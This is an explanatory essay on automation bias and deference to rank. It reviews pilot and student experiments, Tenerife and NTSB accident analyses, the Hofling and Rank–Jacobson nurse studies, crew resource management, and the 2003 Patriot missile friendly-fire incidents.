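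Accountability may still be useful, even though the instructions had no effect on the pilots. Airline pilots already answer to their employers, regulators and passengers, so an experimenter's instructions may add little. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors than other students. The instructions may have worked on them because students in a laboratory normally don't have to answer to anyone for such things.

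Having a second pilot did not eliminate automation bias errors or phantom memories of an engine fire in *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001), in which Mosier, Skitka, Dunbar and McDonnell tested professional two-person crews. Neither training about automation bias nor a prompt to verify made a difference, although Skitka and colleagues had reduced students' commission errors with similar training.

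Pilots may miss contrary evidence partly because they both look at the same things. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent pilot instrument monitoring in the automated multi-crew airline cockpit*, measured both pilots' attention and found that when the pilot flying looked less at the primary flight display and more at the navigation display, the pilot monitoring did the same instead of compensating. Jarvis suggests that some accidents attributed to "inadequate" monitoring may have involved parallel monitoring, in which both pilots watched the same instrument. A first officer who does notice something wrong may also hesitate to correct a captain because of rank.

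### A log of what operators opened

In the first of two experiments, Manzey and colleagues trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system controlled oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity automatically until something broke. A master alarm then came on, and the student had to work out which of nine faults had occurred and send the right repair order. Meanwhile, the student recorded the carbon dioxide level every minute and clicked an icon whenever it appeared.

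Tank levels, flow readings and history graphs were hidden until the student clicked on them, and then appeared for ten seconds. The researchers had worked out in advance which readings a student needed to check for each fault, usually two to four. For the hardest faults, the student also had to intervene in the system and watch what happened. The researchers could therefore tell from the log whether a student had done everything necessary to confirm a diagnosis before sending the repair order.

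A quarter of the students worked without an aid throughout. The others used one of three versions. The simplest gave a diagnosis, the next also listed what to do, and the most automated also carried out the steps once the student confirmed them. The experimenters told the aided students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should check its diagnoses. It correctly diagnosed 18 faults in a row over three 40-minute blocks, then misdiagnosed the next.

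On the ordinary faults, aided students sent the right repair order first almost 100% of the time, compared with about 91% for students without the aid. On the fault that the aid misdiagnosed, 18 of the 42 aided students (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis. Only one of the 14 students without the aid got that fault wrong, so the fault was not especially hard and the aid caused most of the errors.

As in Skitka's simulator, a wrong diagnosis lowered accuracy more than a correct one raised it. The aid raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points on ordinary faults and lowered it by about 36 on the fault it misdiagnosed. If those figures held for other failures, the aid would stop improving overall accuracy once it was wrong about 20% of the time. The break-even rate was the same for Skitka's students, probably by coincidence. This estimate also rests on a single failure, and people change their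 behaviour once they have seen one.

While the aid was reliable, the students made an average of 93.5% of the checks needed to confirm its diagnoses, and this share did not fall significantly over the three blocks. They did stop looking at readings that were useful but not essential. Manzey and colleagues regard this as sensible, because the students had learned which readings they needed to check a diagnosis.

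The students checked less completely when checking took more work. They completed 97.6% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults, 93.1% for medium faults and 91.1% for the hardest. On the hardest faults, students with the most automated aid skipped more steps than the others. These students usually opened the readings but left out the interventions, perhaps because they were used to the aid acting on the system for them.

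The same students also sent the correct repair order faster, in 20.9 seconds on average compared with about 28 for the other two aided groups, even though all three groups received the same diagnoses. But they were not significantly more likely to follow the wrong diagnosis. The commission rates were 36% with the most automated aid, 50% with the aid that listed actions and 43% with the aid that only gave a diagnosis. With 14 students in each group, the experiment could have detected only a very large difference, so it does not refute Sarter and Schroeder's result for recommendations.

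### Three routes to a commission error

Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, seven had not opened all the necessary readings. The other 11 had opened them all, and the readings clearly contradicted the aid. Failure to check, which was Skitka's explanation for why her students followed wrong instructions, therefore accounts for fewer than half of these errors.

A person who opens the right readings may still discount them in favour of the aid, or may look at a reading without taking in what it means. Manzey and colleagues call this second failure "looking-but-not-seeing" and compare it to inattentional blindness, in which people miss something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere. They cite similar evidence from a simulator study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens, in which pilots looked at the display showing the autopilot's mode and still made errors about the mode.

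Students who caught the wrong diagnosis spent much longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, while students who missed it spent the usual time. This was the first hint of looking without seeing, but it is not conclusive. The longer times may only show that people who notice a contradiction stop to think about it, and they do not explain why the other students failed to notice.

The second experiment addressed the question more directly. Another 88 engineering students worked with the most automated version of the aid. The simulation stopped as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the aid's wrong diagnosis. The student then answered questions about what the aid had diagnosed, which readings they had opened, and how those readings related to one another.

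Of the eleven students who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, six had not opened all the necessary readings, and four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen. The remaining student reported the contrary evidence correctly but could not clearly explain why he had followed the aid anyway. Only four of the 77 students who caught the error could not recall all the readings they had opened.

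Three of the four students who could not report the readings said that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, when it had been much lower. They would have seen a standard flow if the aid's diagnosis had been right. This closely resembles the pilots' phantom memory, and here the log shows that the students had opened the reading.

It also leaves some doubt about when the error arose. A student could have read the low flow correctly, dismissed it, and then remembered a normal value because it matched the decision. That would be discounting rather than looking without seeing. The questions came immediately after the decision, so memory had little time to change, but phantom memory is a reason not to rely completely on even immediate reports. The distinction between seeing and not seeing also rests on only five students.

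The three routes need different remedies. Designers can help people who do not open the readings by displaying the readings next to the aid's advice. That would do little for people who look at the readings and see what the aid has led them to expect. They might do better to form a diagnosis before the aid gives one, or to write down each reading so that it is harder to misremember. Manzey and colleagues tested none of these remedies.

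### Earlier failures and long reliable service

The second experiment also tested whether experience with the aid changed how people used it. All 88 students had heard that the aid could be wrong. Half of them then saw it give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Within each half, some students received five correct diagnoses before the final wrong one, and others received 20. The table shows how many followed that final wrong diagnosis.

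| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Seeing the aid fail once cut the error rate by about three-quarters. Manzey and colleagues conclude that trainers should let operators see an aid fail, and two earlier experiments from the same laboratory support this. Between 21% and 75% of participants in those experiments made a commission error, and participants who had never seen the aid fail checked it less. Warning operators that an aid is imperfect seems less effective than letting them see it make a mistake.

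The result is promising but not firm. There were only 11 errors in all, and by an exact test a split as uneven as nine to two would arise by chance about 5% of the time. Nearly all of the difference comes from the students who had received only five correct diagnoses. Among those who had received 20, three of the 22 without an earlier failure erred, as did two of the 22 with one. The protection may therefore have worn off after 20 correct diagnoses, which matters because an operator who sees one failure in training may go years before the next.

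The checking records suggest that the effect of seeing an early failure lasted longer. Among the students who received 20 correct diagnoses, those who had seen an early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings over the whole session, compared with 92.0% for the others. The gap did not shrink significantly from one block to the next. The students who had seen a failure kept checking well, but there were too few errors to show whether their checking still protected them at the end.

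Students' trust in the aid, however, which they rated on a ten-point scale, fell sharply after a single early failure. It took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, and these students still never trusted the aid as much as those who had not yet seen it fail. When the latter group saw their first failure at the end of the session, their trust dropped slightly below where it had started.

The students therefore regained much of their trust in the aid without checking it any less. In Skitka's simulator, students followed an aid that they trusted too little. In both cases, people's trust in the aid was a poor guide to how they used it. This is good news for training, because an operator can recover from seeing the aid fail in a demonstration and keep both using it and checking it.

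### Parasuraman and Manzey's attentional model

The attentional model in Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review starts with "complacency potential", a person's readiness to leave the checking to the aid. This readiness depends partly on how reliable and consistent the aid is and how much of the work it does. It also depends on lasting traits of the person, such as attitudes to technology and confidence in doing the task unaided.

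Whether this readiness reduces checking depends on the situation, above all on task load. People with a single task have attention to spare and usually keep watching the aid. When they have several tasks, they attend to the ones that nobody else is doing and check the aid less. Tiredness and low motivation also reduce checking.

People then look at the underlying readings less often, or look without thinking about what they mean. Their picture of the situation becomes incomplete or out of date, but this does no visible harm as long as the aid is right. Because this saves effort and seems harmless, they become more willing to leave the checking to the aid next time. If the aid is right 99% of the time, a person who never checks anything has about a 60% chance of getting through 50 cases without a mishap.

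If the aid fails while the person is attending to something else, the person makes an omission or commission error. Noticing the error makes the person less ready to depend on the aid. Phantom memory could prevent this correction by keeping people from finding out about their errors, although the model was not designed to explain phantom memory.

The model implies that expertise offers limited protection. Experts are better at recognising a contradictory reading, and Schriver and colleagues, cited by Manzey and colleagues, found that experts give more attention to the relevant cues when something has failed. But experts also have the most experience of their equipment working without incident, and under heavy load they too attend to the tasks that the aid is not doing.

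Manzey's second experiment partly tested the feedback loops, and its results support only part of the model. Trust rose and fell as expected, but long periods of reliable service did not lead to more errors. Students who had never seen a failure erred less often after 20 correct diagnoses than after five, though the difference was not significant. The students also did not check fewer of the necessary readings as time went on. The loop may take more than two hours to affect behaviour, since real operators develop habits over months or years.

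Moray and Inagaki made an older criticism that applies to much of the research behind the model. Missing a failure does not prove that a person was complacent, because even someone who checks the instruments as well as possible will sometimes be looking elsewhere. To show complacency, a researcher needs a standard for how much checking was appropriate. Manzey and colleagues set such a standard for diagnosis by defining the necessary readings in advance. This is harder to do for ordinary monitoring, where the right amount of checking depends on how often the system fails and what else the operator has to do.

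The model can also be fitted to almost any pattern of errors after the fact, because it makes complacency depend on the system, the task, the person's traits and the person's state on the day. Because it is about attention, it explains little about people who understand the contrary evidence and still follow the aid. Such discounting was rare in Manzey's laboratory, where the aid's own record was the only reason to trust it. It could be more common where an employer or a commander endorses the advice.

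### Pilots' dependence on automation since then

Later research on pilots has dealt more with what happens when they have to take over from automation. Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots’ Performance* (2014) reports a study indicating that pilots who rely too much on automation can lose the thinking skills they need to adapt to unexpected situations. This loss would make commission errors harder to prevent, because a pilot out of practice at working out the aircraft's state is less able to recognise that an alert is wrong.

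At the end of the first experiment, all the Berlin students went back to working without an aid. They diagnosed faults as well as before, and faster. But those who had used the most automated version of the aid had not improved at keeping the oxygen level in range by hand, while the other aided students had. That version carried out the actions for them, which seems to have deprived them of practice. Their diagnostic skill may have survived because they had used the aid for only two hours and had kept checking its diagnoses.

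In *Investigating Flight Crew Recovery Capabilities Regarding System Failures*, ten airline crews faced an unannounced failure in a full flight simulator. Crews who did more to diagnose the failure, knew the systems better and worked together better performed much better than crews who did not. The study was small and did not manipulate how much crews diagnosed, so it cannot show whether diagnosing helped or whether better crews also tended to diagnose more. SKYbrary's *Cockpit Automation*, an aviation safety reference article updated in November 2025, still lists misunderstood or mishandled automation as a possible cause of significant incidents.

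Pilots can also depend too heavily on alerts that are true. In November 2010 an engine of Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380, broke apart after take-off from Singapore, and debris damaged many of the aircraft's systems. Mosier, Fischer and colleagues recount that the crew spent much of the next 90 minutes working through the actions that the monitoring system listed for each fault. The list often repeated steps they had already taken, while a fuel leak left the aircraft increasingly unbalanced. The crew could not plan the emergency landing until they eventually set the list aside and worked out which systems still functioned. They then landed successfully.

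## Rank in the cockpit and on the hospital ward

A captain can mislead a crew into the same omission and commission errors that a faulty warning display can cause.

### Tenerife, 27 March 1977

On 27 March 1977 a KLM Boeing 747 began its take-off at Los Rodeos airport on Tenerife while a Pan Am 747 was still taxiing along the same runway in low cloud. The collision killed 583 people and remains the deadliest accident in aviation history.

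The cockpit transcript in the US Federal Aviation Administration's case study *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121* shows that the KLM co-pilot's first challenge worked. He told the captain to wait because they had no clearance from air traffic control, and the captain told him to ask for it. The controller then gave them the route to fly after take-off, which is not permission to take off. The captain started the take-off while the co-pilot was still reading the route back. This time the co-pilot did not object. He ended the readback by saying they were "now at take-off", and the controller took this to mean they were in position and waiting.

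The controller told KLM to stand by, and Pan Am's crew radioed that they were still on the runway. The two messages overlapped, and a whistling noise made both hard to hear in the KLM cockpit. The next exchange was audible there, and in it Pan Am's crew promised to report when clear of the runway. The KLM flight engineer, the third member of the crew, asked the captain whether Pan Am was "not clear, then". The captain did not catch the question, so the engineer repeated it, and the captain answered with an emphatic yes. Neither junior crew member said anything more, and the aircraft collided about 13 seconds later.

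The engineer made a commission error when he accepted the captain's statement that Pan Am was off the runway, despite having heard that it was still there. The co-pilot's silence about the missing take-off clearance is closer to an omission error, although by then he may have thought they had clearance.

*Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978), by Spain's Secretary of Civil Aviation, names the captain's actions as the fundamental cause. Its conclusions also list contributing factors, including strict new Dutch limits on duty time, drifting cloud, the overlapping messages and the ambiguous wording. The list does not include the juniors' deference, but a more tentative passage of the report, which the FAA quotes, suggests that the captain's "great prestige" may have made it hard for the juniors to imagine him making such an error.

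That passage is about belief in the captain's judgement. McCreary, Pollard and colleagues (1998) suggest fear as well: the captain's seniority may have intimidated the juniors, and under stress they may have reverted to excessive deference. Nobody can settle the question from the recording, and nobody could ask the crew, because everyone aboard the KLM aircraft died. But belief seems the more likely explanation for the engineer's silence, because if he had been sure that the runway was blocked, he would hardly have risked his own life to avoid a rebuke.

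The captain's own error may have had little to do with rank. McCreary and colleagues cite the organisational psychologist Karl Weick's theory that people under stress return to the responses they learned first. The captain had been an instructor for more than ten years and had only recently gone back to flying routes. In a simulator, the instructor plays the controller and issues the take-off instruction himself.

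### Unchallenged errors in 37 accidents

Measuring how often juniors fail to correct their seniors requires data from many accidents. *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, examined 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the board had cited the crew's actions as a cause or contributing factor. It identified 302 errors. In 70 of them, a crew member failed to notice or challenge someone else's error, and these failures occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents. In 53 of the 70, the uncorrected error was one that investigators had named as a cause of the accident.

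Crews challenged some kinds of error much less often than others. The table compares all the original errors with the number of failures to challenge them.

| Type of error | Errors | Failures to challenge | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness, such as descending too early | 19 | 13 | 68% |
| Tactical decision, such as continuing a bad approach | 51 | 28 | 55% |
| Aircraft handling | 46 | 9 | 20% |
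| Procedural, such as skipping a checklist | 73 | 11 | 15% |
| All others | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| Total | 232 | 70 | 30% |

The ratios are approximate. Where several similar errors went unchallenged together, the NTSB linked the failure to challenge them to only one of the errors, and it recorded no failure when it lacked the evidence. Even so, the gap between tactical decisions and procedures is large. Captains made 49 of the 51 tactical decision errors. To challenge one, a first officer (the co-pilot) has to say that the captain's judgement is wrong, while pointing out a skipped checklist item means stating a fact.

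Of the 28 unchallenged tactical errors, 20 were failures to act when the situation called for a change. The typical tactical error in the study was failing to abandon a landing and go around for another attempt. The NTSB points out that such inaction gives the first officer no clear moment to speak. The captain may still have seconds or minutes to act, and the first officer may wait in the hope that he will. The students in Skitka's simulator had a similar difficulty when the aid stayed silent, because they had no cue for when to look.

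This pattern would arise if first officers were afraid to question captains' decisions or if they found bad decisions harder to recognise. The NTSB could not tell from its records whether a crew member had missed an error or had noticed it and kept quiet. In one accident, the captain failed to compare the remaining fuel with the time and distance to the airport, and the first officer evidently had a concern but did not express it in time. In most of the other cases, it is not known whether the first officer noticed the error.

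### Who was flying

Captains and first officers usually take turns at the controls, so the captain flies about half of all flights. The captain was flying in 30 of the 37 accidents, or 81%. Part of the excess arises because captains often take the controls in bad weather and normally steer on the ground. The NTSB therefore set aside 22 accidents in which such circumstances might have put the captain at the controls. The captain was flying in 13 of the remaining 15. If each pilot had been equally likely to be flying, the captain would have been flying in 13 or more of those 15 by chance about once in 270 times.

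An authority gradient would produce this result, because a first officer has to challenge a superior to correct the captain's mistake at the controls, while a captain can readily correct the first officer or take over. But the NTSB declined to draw a conclusion from the figure, and workload could also explain it. In a NASA simulator experiment, captains took longer to decide to shut down a failing engine when they were also flying. An accident may therefore be more likely with the captain at the controls because the person responsible for decisions is busy.

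First officers were the monitoring pilot in most of the accidents, so they had most of the opportunities to challenge. Their 54 of the 70 failures to challenge are therefore not further evidence of deference. Captains made ten of the failures and flight engineers made six. First officers made about 1.8 failures per accident when the captain was flying, and captains made about 1.4 when the first officer was flying. The difference means little because the first officer was flying in only seven accidents. Any effect of rank would show mainly in how many errors became accidents at all, which a study of accidents cannot measure because it leaves out every flight on which a challenge succeeded.

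Of the 16 crews with suitable records, seven (44%) were on their first flight together, compared with an estimated 3% to 11% of flights at four airlines. The NTSB also cites a 1986 NASA experiment in which crews who had recently flown together made fewer serious errors than crews who had not. A first officer who is new to a captain does not know how the captain will take a correction, but unfamiliar crews may also make more errors because they coordinate less well.

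Formal rank does not always determine who defers to whom. In December 1990 a DC-9 taxied onto an active runway at Detroit, where an airliner taking off struck it. Investigators included "a virtual reversal of roles" between the DC-9's pilots in their finding of probable cause.

### Two experiments with telephoned drug orders

An experimenter can present every junior with the same mistake by a senior, which is not possible with accident records. In *An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships* (1966), Charles Hofling and colleagues had an unknown "doctor" telephone nurses on duty in hospital wards. He told each nurse to give a patient 20 mg of a drug called Astroten and said he would sign the order when he arrived. The nurse found the drug on the ward in a box whose label gave 10 mg as the maximum daily dose. The drug was fictitious, and the capsules were harmless. Hospital rules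 barred nurses from taking such an order by telephone, and the drug was not on the ward's approved list.

Of the 22 nurses, 21 set out to give the dose before an observer stopped them. When the researchers described the situation to other nurses and nursing students, nearly all predicted that they would refuse. Like the pilots who shut down an engine because of a false fire message, the nurses on the wards acted against a standard that members of their profession endorsed when they had time to think.

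About half of the nurses who complied said afterwards that they had noticed the excessive dose. They clearly made commission errors under the rule that classifies an error by what the person had seen. The others had the label in their hands but did not register that it conflicted with the order, much like the Berlin students who opened the right readings and missed what they meant. These nurses also followed a wrong order, but their error began when they failed to notice the conflict.

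In *Hospital Nurses' Compliance with Medication Overdose Orders* (1977), Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the experiment with two important changes. They ordered an overdose of Valium, a sedative that nurses knew well, instead of an unknown drug, and they let the nurses talk to colleagues. The caller used the name of a doctor on the hospital's staff, which if anything should have increased his authority. Only two of the 18 nurses were ready to give the overdose.

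Compliance fell from 95% to 11%, a difference too large for chance to explain even with such small groups of nurses. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to almost 100% under Hofling's conditions, and from 1% to 35% under Rank and Jacobson's.

Knowing the drug probably changed what the nurses believed about the dose. A nurse who has never heard of Astroten has only the printed label to weigh against the doctor's order, and may assume that he knows of a use the label does not cover, whereas a nurse who gives Valium every week knows from experience what a normal dose is. Colleagues could have confirmed that the dose was too high. They could also have made refusal less daunting, since a nurse who has consulted others is no longer relying on her judgement alone to oppose a doctor.

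The experiments cannot show how much each change contributed, because Rank and Jacobson made both together. Nurses may also have become more willing to question doctors in the eleven years between the experiments. To separate the effects of the two changes, an experimenter would have to test a familiar drug with a nurse working alone, and an unfamiliar one with colleagues available.

A nurse who already doubts an order can take a specific question to a colleague, whereas Skitka's pairs of students had to detect the aid's errors in the first place. This difference may explain why nurses benefit from colleagues even though the student pairs caught no more errors than individuals did.

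### Belief, fear and shared responsibility

A junior may defer to a senior because they believe the senior knows better, or because they fear punishment or embarrassment. Team members may also leave a problem to one another because they share responsibility for it, even when they are equal in rank.

Believing that the senior is right most directly causes commission errors, because the junior explains away contrary evidence. She may assume that the label is out of date, or that the captain heard something on the radio. This belief can also cause omission errors when the junior stops checking a senior who seems never to be wrong. It is the human counterpart of over-trust in AI, and the remedy is similar. The junior needs knowledge of her own and some experience of seniors making mistakes.

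Fear leads a junior to carry out a senior's order that she knows is wrong, which is a commission error, and to stay silent when the senior overlooks something, which is an omission error. A trainee who already knows about the patient's allergy needs a rule that requires her to speak up, and a senior who will not make her regret doing so, rather than more knowledge.

Shared responsibility mainly produces omissions, since each person assumes somebody else is watching or will speak up. Rank can make this worse by giving the junior an obvious person to wait for. It helps to assign the check to a named person and have that person say aloud whether it is done, so everyone knows.

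### Crew resource management

Airlines have tried to address all of these causes with crew resource management (CRM), training that teaches crews to use every available source of information, including one another. Shively, Lachter and colleagues, in *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, trace CRM to accidents of the 1970s and to a simulator study that linked a captain's leadership and communication style to the crew's performance. Early courses borrowed from business management and assessed pilots' personalities, which pilots disliked. Later courses taught specific behaviours that an instructor could observe and grade in a simulator.

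One such behaviour is graded assertiveness. A junior begins with a question or hint, then states the concern outright, then proposes a specific action, and finally intervenes if the danger is close and the senior still does not respond. At Tenerife the engineer stopped at the first step, asking a question that invited an answer from the person with more authority. "Pan Am is still on the runway, stop the take-off" would have given the captain something to act on. The FAA also attributes part of the outcome to the engineer's "lack of insistence".

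CRM also makes it a duty to challenge other crew members. In a routine that Shively and colleagues describe as "Verbalize, Verify, Monitor", a pilot says what he is about to do, the other pilot confirms that it is right, and both then watch the result. The captain therefore asks for a check before anyone needs to object. Crews now also learn in training to expect errors from everyone, so that pointing one out carries less stigma.

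Fixed limits can turn a dispute about judgement into a question of fact. Airlines specify points during an approach, such as 500 feet above the ground, at which the aircraft's speed, rate of descent and configuration must be within set limits. If they are not, the captain should go around. To challenge the captain, a first officer then only needs to read out a number. Such limits are not sufficient. Half of the 16 failures to go around in the accidents the NTSB reviewed involved an approach outside the limits, and in two accidents the captain continued past more than one of the points.

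When a captain flies perfectly in a simulator, the first officer has nothing to challenge, so the NTSB proposed that airlines sometimes have the flying pilot make an error on purpose. It accepted that this might teach bad habits but thought the benefit would be greater. It also recommended that captains practise being challenged. The timing of training mattered too, because more than half of the first officers in the accidents were in their first year in that position, and some airlines gave no crew simulator training to pilots who were becoming first officers.

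The evidence that CRM changes behaviour is better than the evidence that it prevents accidents. *Team Training in the Skies* (Eduardo Salas and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 58 published accounts of the training. Participants generally liked it, learned from it and changed their behaviour in the intended direction, but the review could not establish an effect on safety. Improvements may also fade. The NTSB quotes FAA guidance that attitudes tend to return to their former levels without recurrent training.

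Accident counts are weak evidence of whether the training works. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examined 169 accidents involving major airlines from 1983 to 1995. Pilots' performance was a partial cause of about 30% of them, and in about 15 of those accidents the pilots had not applied CRM principles correctly. In the 1994 crash at Charlotte, North Carolina, which killed 37 people, the captain gave a wrong order after a sudden change of wind, and the first officer did not question it. Such cases show that pilots can still fail to challenge a captain where they are expected to speak up. To estimate what CRM prevents, we would also need to know how often crews neglect it on flights that land safely.

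Hospitals provide a more direct test because deaths after surgery are common enough to compare. *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily et al., 2010) studied hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Surgical mortality fell by 18% over a year at 74 facilities that had introduced training based on CRM, and by 7% at 34 that had not yet done so. The facilities were not randomly assigned, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The programme also included checklists and briefings before operations, so the results do not show how much of the benefit came from juniors speaking up.

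### When a senior endorses the machine

None of the experiments described so far varied both a person's rank and a machine's advice, so they cannot show whether, or how much, a senior colleague's support makes a machine's wrong recommendation harder to resist.

An experiment could answer this by giving juniors the same wrong recommendation from an aid alone, a senior alone, and an aid endorsed by a senior, with an unaided group as the baseline. It would also need to record whether the senior seemed to have examined the case, because that affects how much evidence the endorsement adds. Suppose that an aid and a consultant are each right in 90% of yes-or-no diagnoses, and that both answers are equally likely beforehand. If the consultant independently reaches the same answer as the aid, the chance that it is right rises to about 99% (odds of 81 to 1). If she merely repeats the aid's answer,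 the chance is still 90%. A trainee who mistakes the repetition for a second opinion will think an error is about eight times less likely than it is, even if he has no fear of the consultant.

Fear could add to this effect, because a trainee who rejects the aid's advice now has to contradict a superior too. But an aid could also help a junior disagree with a senior, because "the system shows a conflict" is easier to say than "you are wrong". Shively and colleagues propose extending CRM to automated systems, which they argue are becoming capable enough to count as teammates. People and systems would communicate in both directions and back each other up.

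A machine can warn a captain as readily as a first officer because it has no career to protect, but the captain can still disregard the warning. Examples of crew error in the NTSB's study include turning off the ground proximity warning system, which alerts pilots when they are about to fly into terrain. Automation can also make it harder for pilots to check each other. A first officer can see the captain pull a lever, but cannot easily see what the captain types into the flight computer.

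## Patriot missile crews in 2003 and officer cadets with AI advice

Patriot batteries track incoming missiles and aircraft by radar and shoot them down. The US Army had taught their crews to trust the system's software, so the software's advice carried the Army's authority. During the invasion of Iraq in spring 2003, Patriot missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. In a third incident, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired on it, but nobody was hurt.

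Patriot did well at its main task. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, the batteries fired at all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas they were defending, and none of the missiles caused damage or casualties. Including the two friendly aircraft, there were 11 engagements, and two (18%) were mistakes. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, a study of how software contributes to military accidents, counts three mistakes in 12 engagements, apparently because he includes the F-16.

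### A Tornado classified as a missile

At 2.48 a.m. on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. As it began its descent, a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters. The battery's screen showed a missile coming straight at it. The Tornado did not answer the battery's identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, to which a friendly aircraft should reply automatically. The Patriot crew then fired in self-defence, killing the two airmen aboard.

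The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, states that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide and complied with their rules of engagement. The Cove, an Australian Army website, puts the time from classification to the Tornado's destruction at three minutes, including the missile's flight.

Little of the information the crew received contradicted the symbol. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted form of IFF, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of aircraft in the area. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified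 the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The IFF query was a weaker check than it appears because the computer had already used the missing reply when it classified the Tornado as a missile. A reply to the encrypted query would have prevented that classification, so an aircraft shown on the screen as a missile was unlikely to reply when the crew checked. The missing reply was therefore not independent evidence that the classification was correct.

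### An order that fired a missile

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the fullest account of the second shootdown. Hawley, an Army psychologist, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s and led an Army study of the incidents. After the Tornado was lost, commanders kept the system in automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it, but put the launchers on standby. The system then could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready, which gave commanders time for a second look.

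About a week after the F-16 incident, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only wanted to prepare to fire, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and killed the pilot.

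An Army board recommended reprimanding the director because it thought there had been enough evidence to abort the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight bias, and doubts that the launch crew knew they had engaged an F/A-18. The director's first mistake was to misjudge a setting that determined the effect of an order the director gave. This differs from the commission errors in Skitka's simulator, because the director did not decide to follow the machine's advice to fire. Failing to abort, if there was time and evidence to do so, would be closer to an omission error.

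The system's mode when it shot down the Tornado is less clear. The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew launched the missile. CSET reports that in some of the 2003 incidents an operator confirmed the engagement in semi-automatic mode, in which the system cannot fire without approval. But Hawley describes the standby order as a way for the system to "remain" in automatic mode, which suggests that at least some batteries were already using that mode.

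### Causes outside the crew

The British inquiry identified eight contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado.

| Factor | What the inquiry found |
|---|---|
| Classification criteria | The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado |
| Rules of engagement | The rules did not adequately protect a friendly aircraft from misclassification and attack |
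| Firing doctrine and training | Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms |
| Isolated operation | The crew lacked the equipment to see the wider air picture |
| Patriot's IFF procedures | The battery lacked the codes for unencrypted IFF |
| The Tornado's IFF | The equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power, of which the airmen had no warning |
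| Routes and airspace control | The return route did not take account of where the batteries were |
| Instructions to aircrew | The guidance on flying without IFF was misleading |

Only doctrine and training bear directly on how much the crew relied on the machine, and even on those points the inquiry described what the Army had taught the crew. Caplin (2004), the British minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said that "no single cause was to blame".

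The Defense Science Board also emphasised conditions that no battery crew controlled. Encrypted IFF had performed poorly in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. The board found that the military's air defence systems did not share information nearly as well as people assumed. Finally, Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were about 41,000 coalition flights and only nine ballistic missiles to engage.

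At that ratio, even a good classifier can give mostly false warnings, as can happen with alarms for rare faults. If the software recognised every ballistic missile but mistook one friendly flight in 2,000 for a missile, it would raise about 20 false alarms and nine true ones. In a war with thousands of missiles and few friendly aircraft, nearly all of its warnings would be right. A crew that correctly judged the software's reliability under missile attack could therefore still over-trust it in Iraq.

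The automatic mode came from an earlier system, Safeguard, which was designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley writes that this mode gave Patriot operators few chances to influence an engagement, and that when Patriot entered service, the Army advised crews not to use it. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War led the Army to rely on automatic mode, while assigning less experienced crews and giving them less training. Hawley had warned against this in an unpublished paper in 1992. He has an interest in showing that he was right, but the Defense Science Board and the British inquiry also criticised the training.

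Ding traces the problem back to how the US military buys software. Under the "waterfall" method, developers fix the requirements at the start and get most user feedback only when the system is nearly finished. This helps explain why Patriot's designers left operators to deal with ambiguous tracks without good ways to do so, but it explains less about the missing codes and communications equipment. Ding also treats problems with Patriot's IFF as central to the incidents, but in the Tornado case the British inquiry found that the battery's encrypted IFF was working and the aircraft's was not.

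The doctrine of firing early existed because a crew that hesitates over a real missile may die or fail to protect others. In the last days of the 1991 war, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks. Ding reports that a timing error in the software had grown during long continuous operation, and that engineers had already written a correction. The crew could not have corrected the timing by trusting the system more or less.

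### Patriot and Aegis crews

The US Navy has a similar system, Aegis, which defends ships against missiles and aircraft. Both systems can identify a threat and fire without a person's approval, and both let an operator halt an automatic engagement. CSET compares them to show how two organisations can use similar technology differently.

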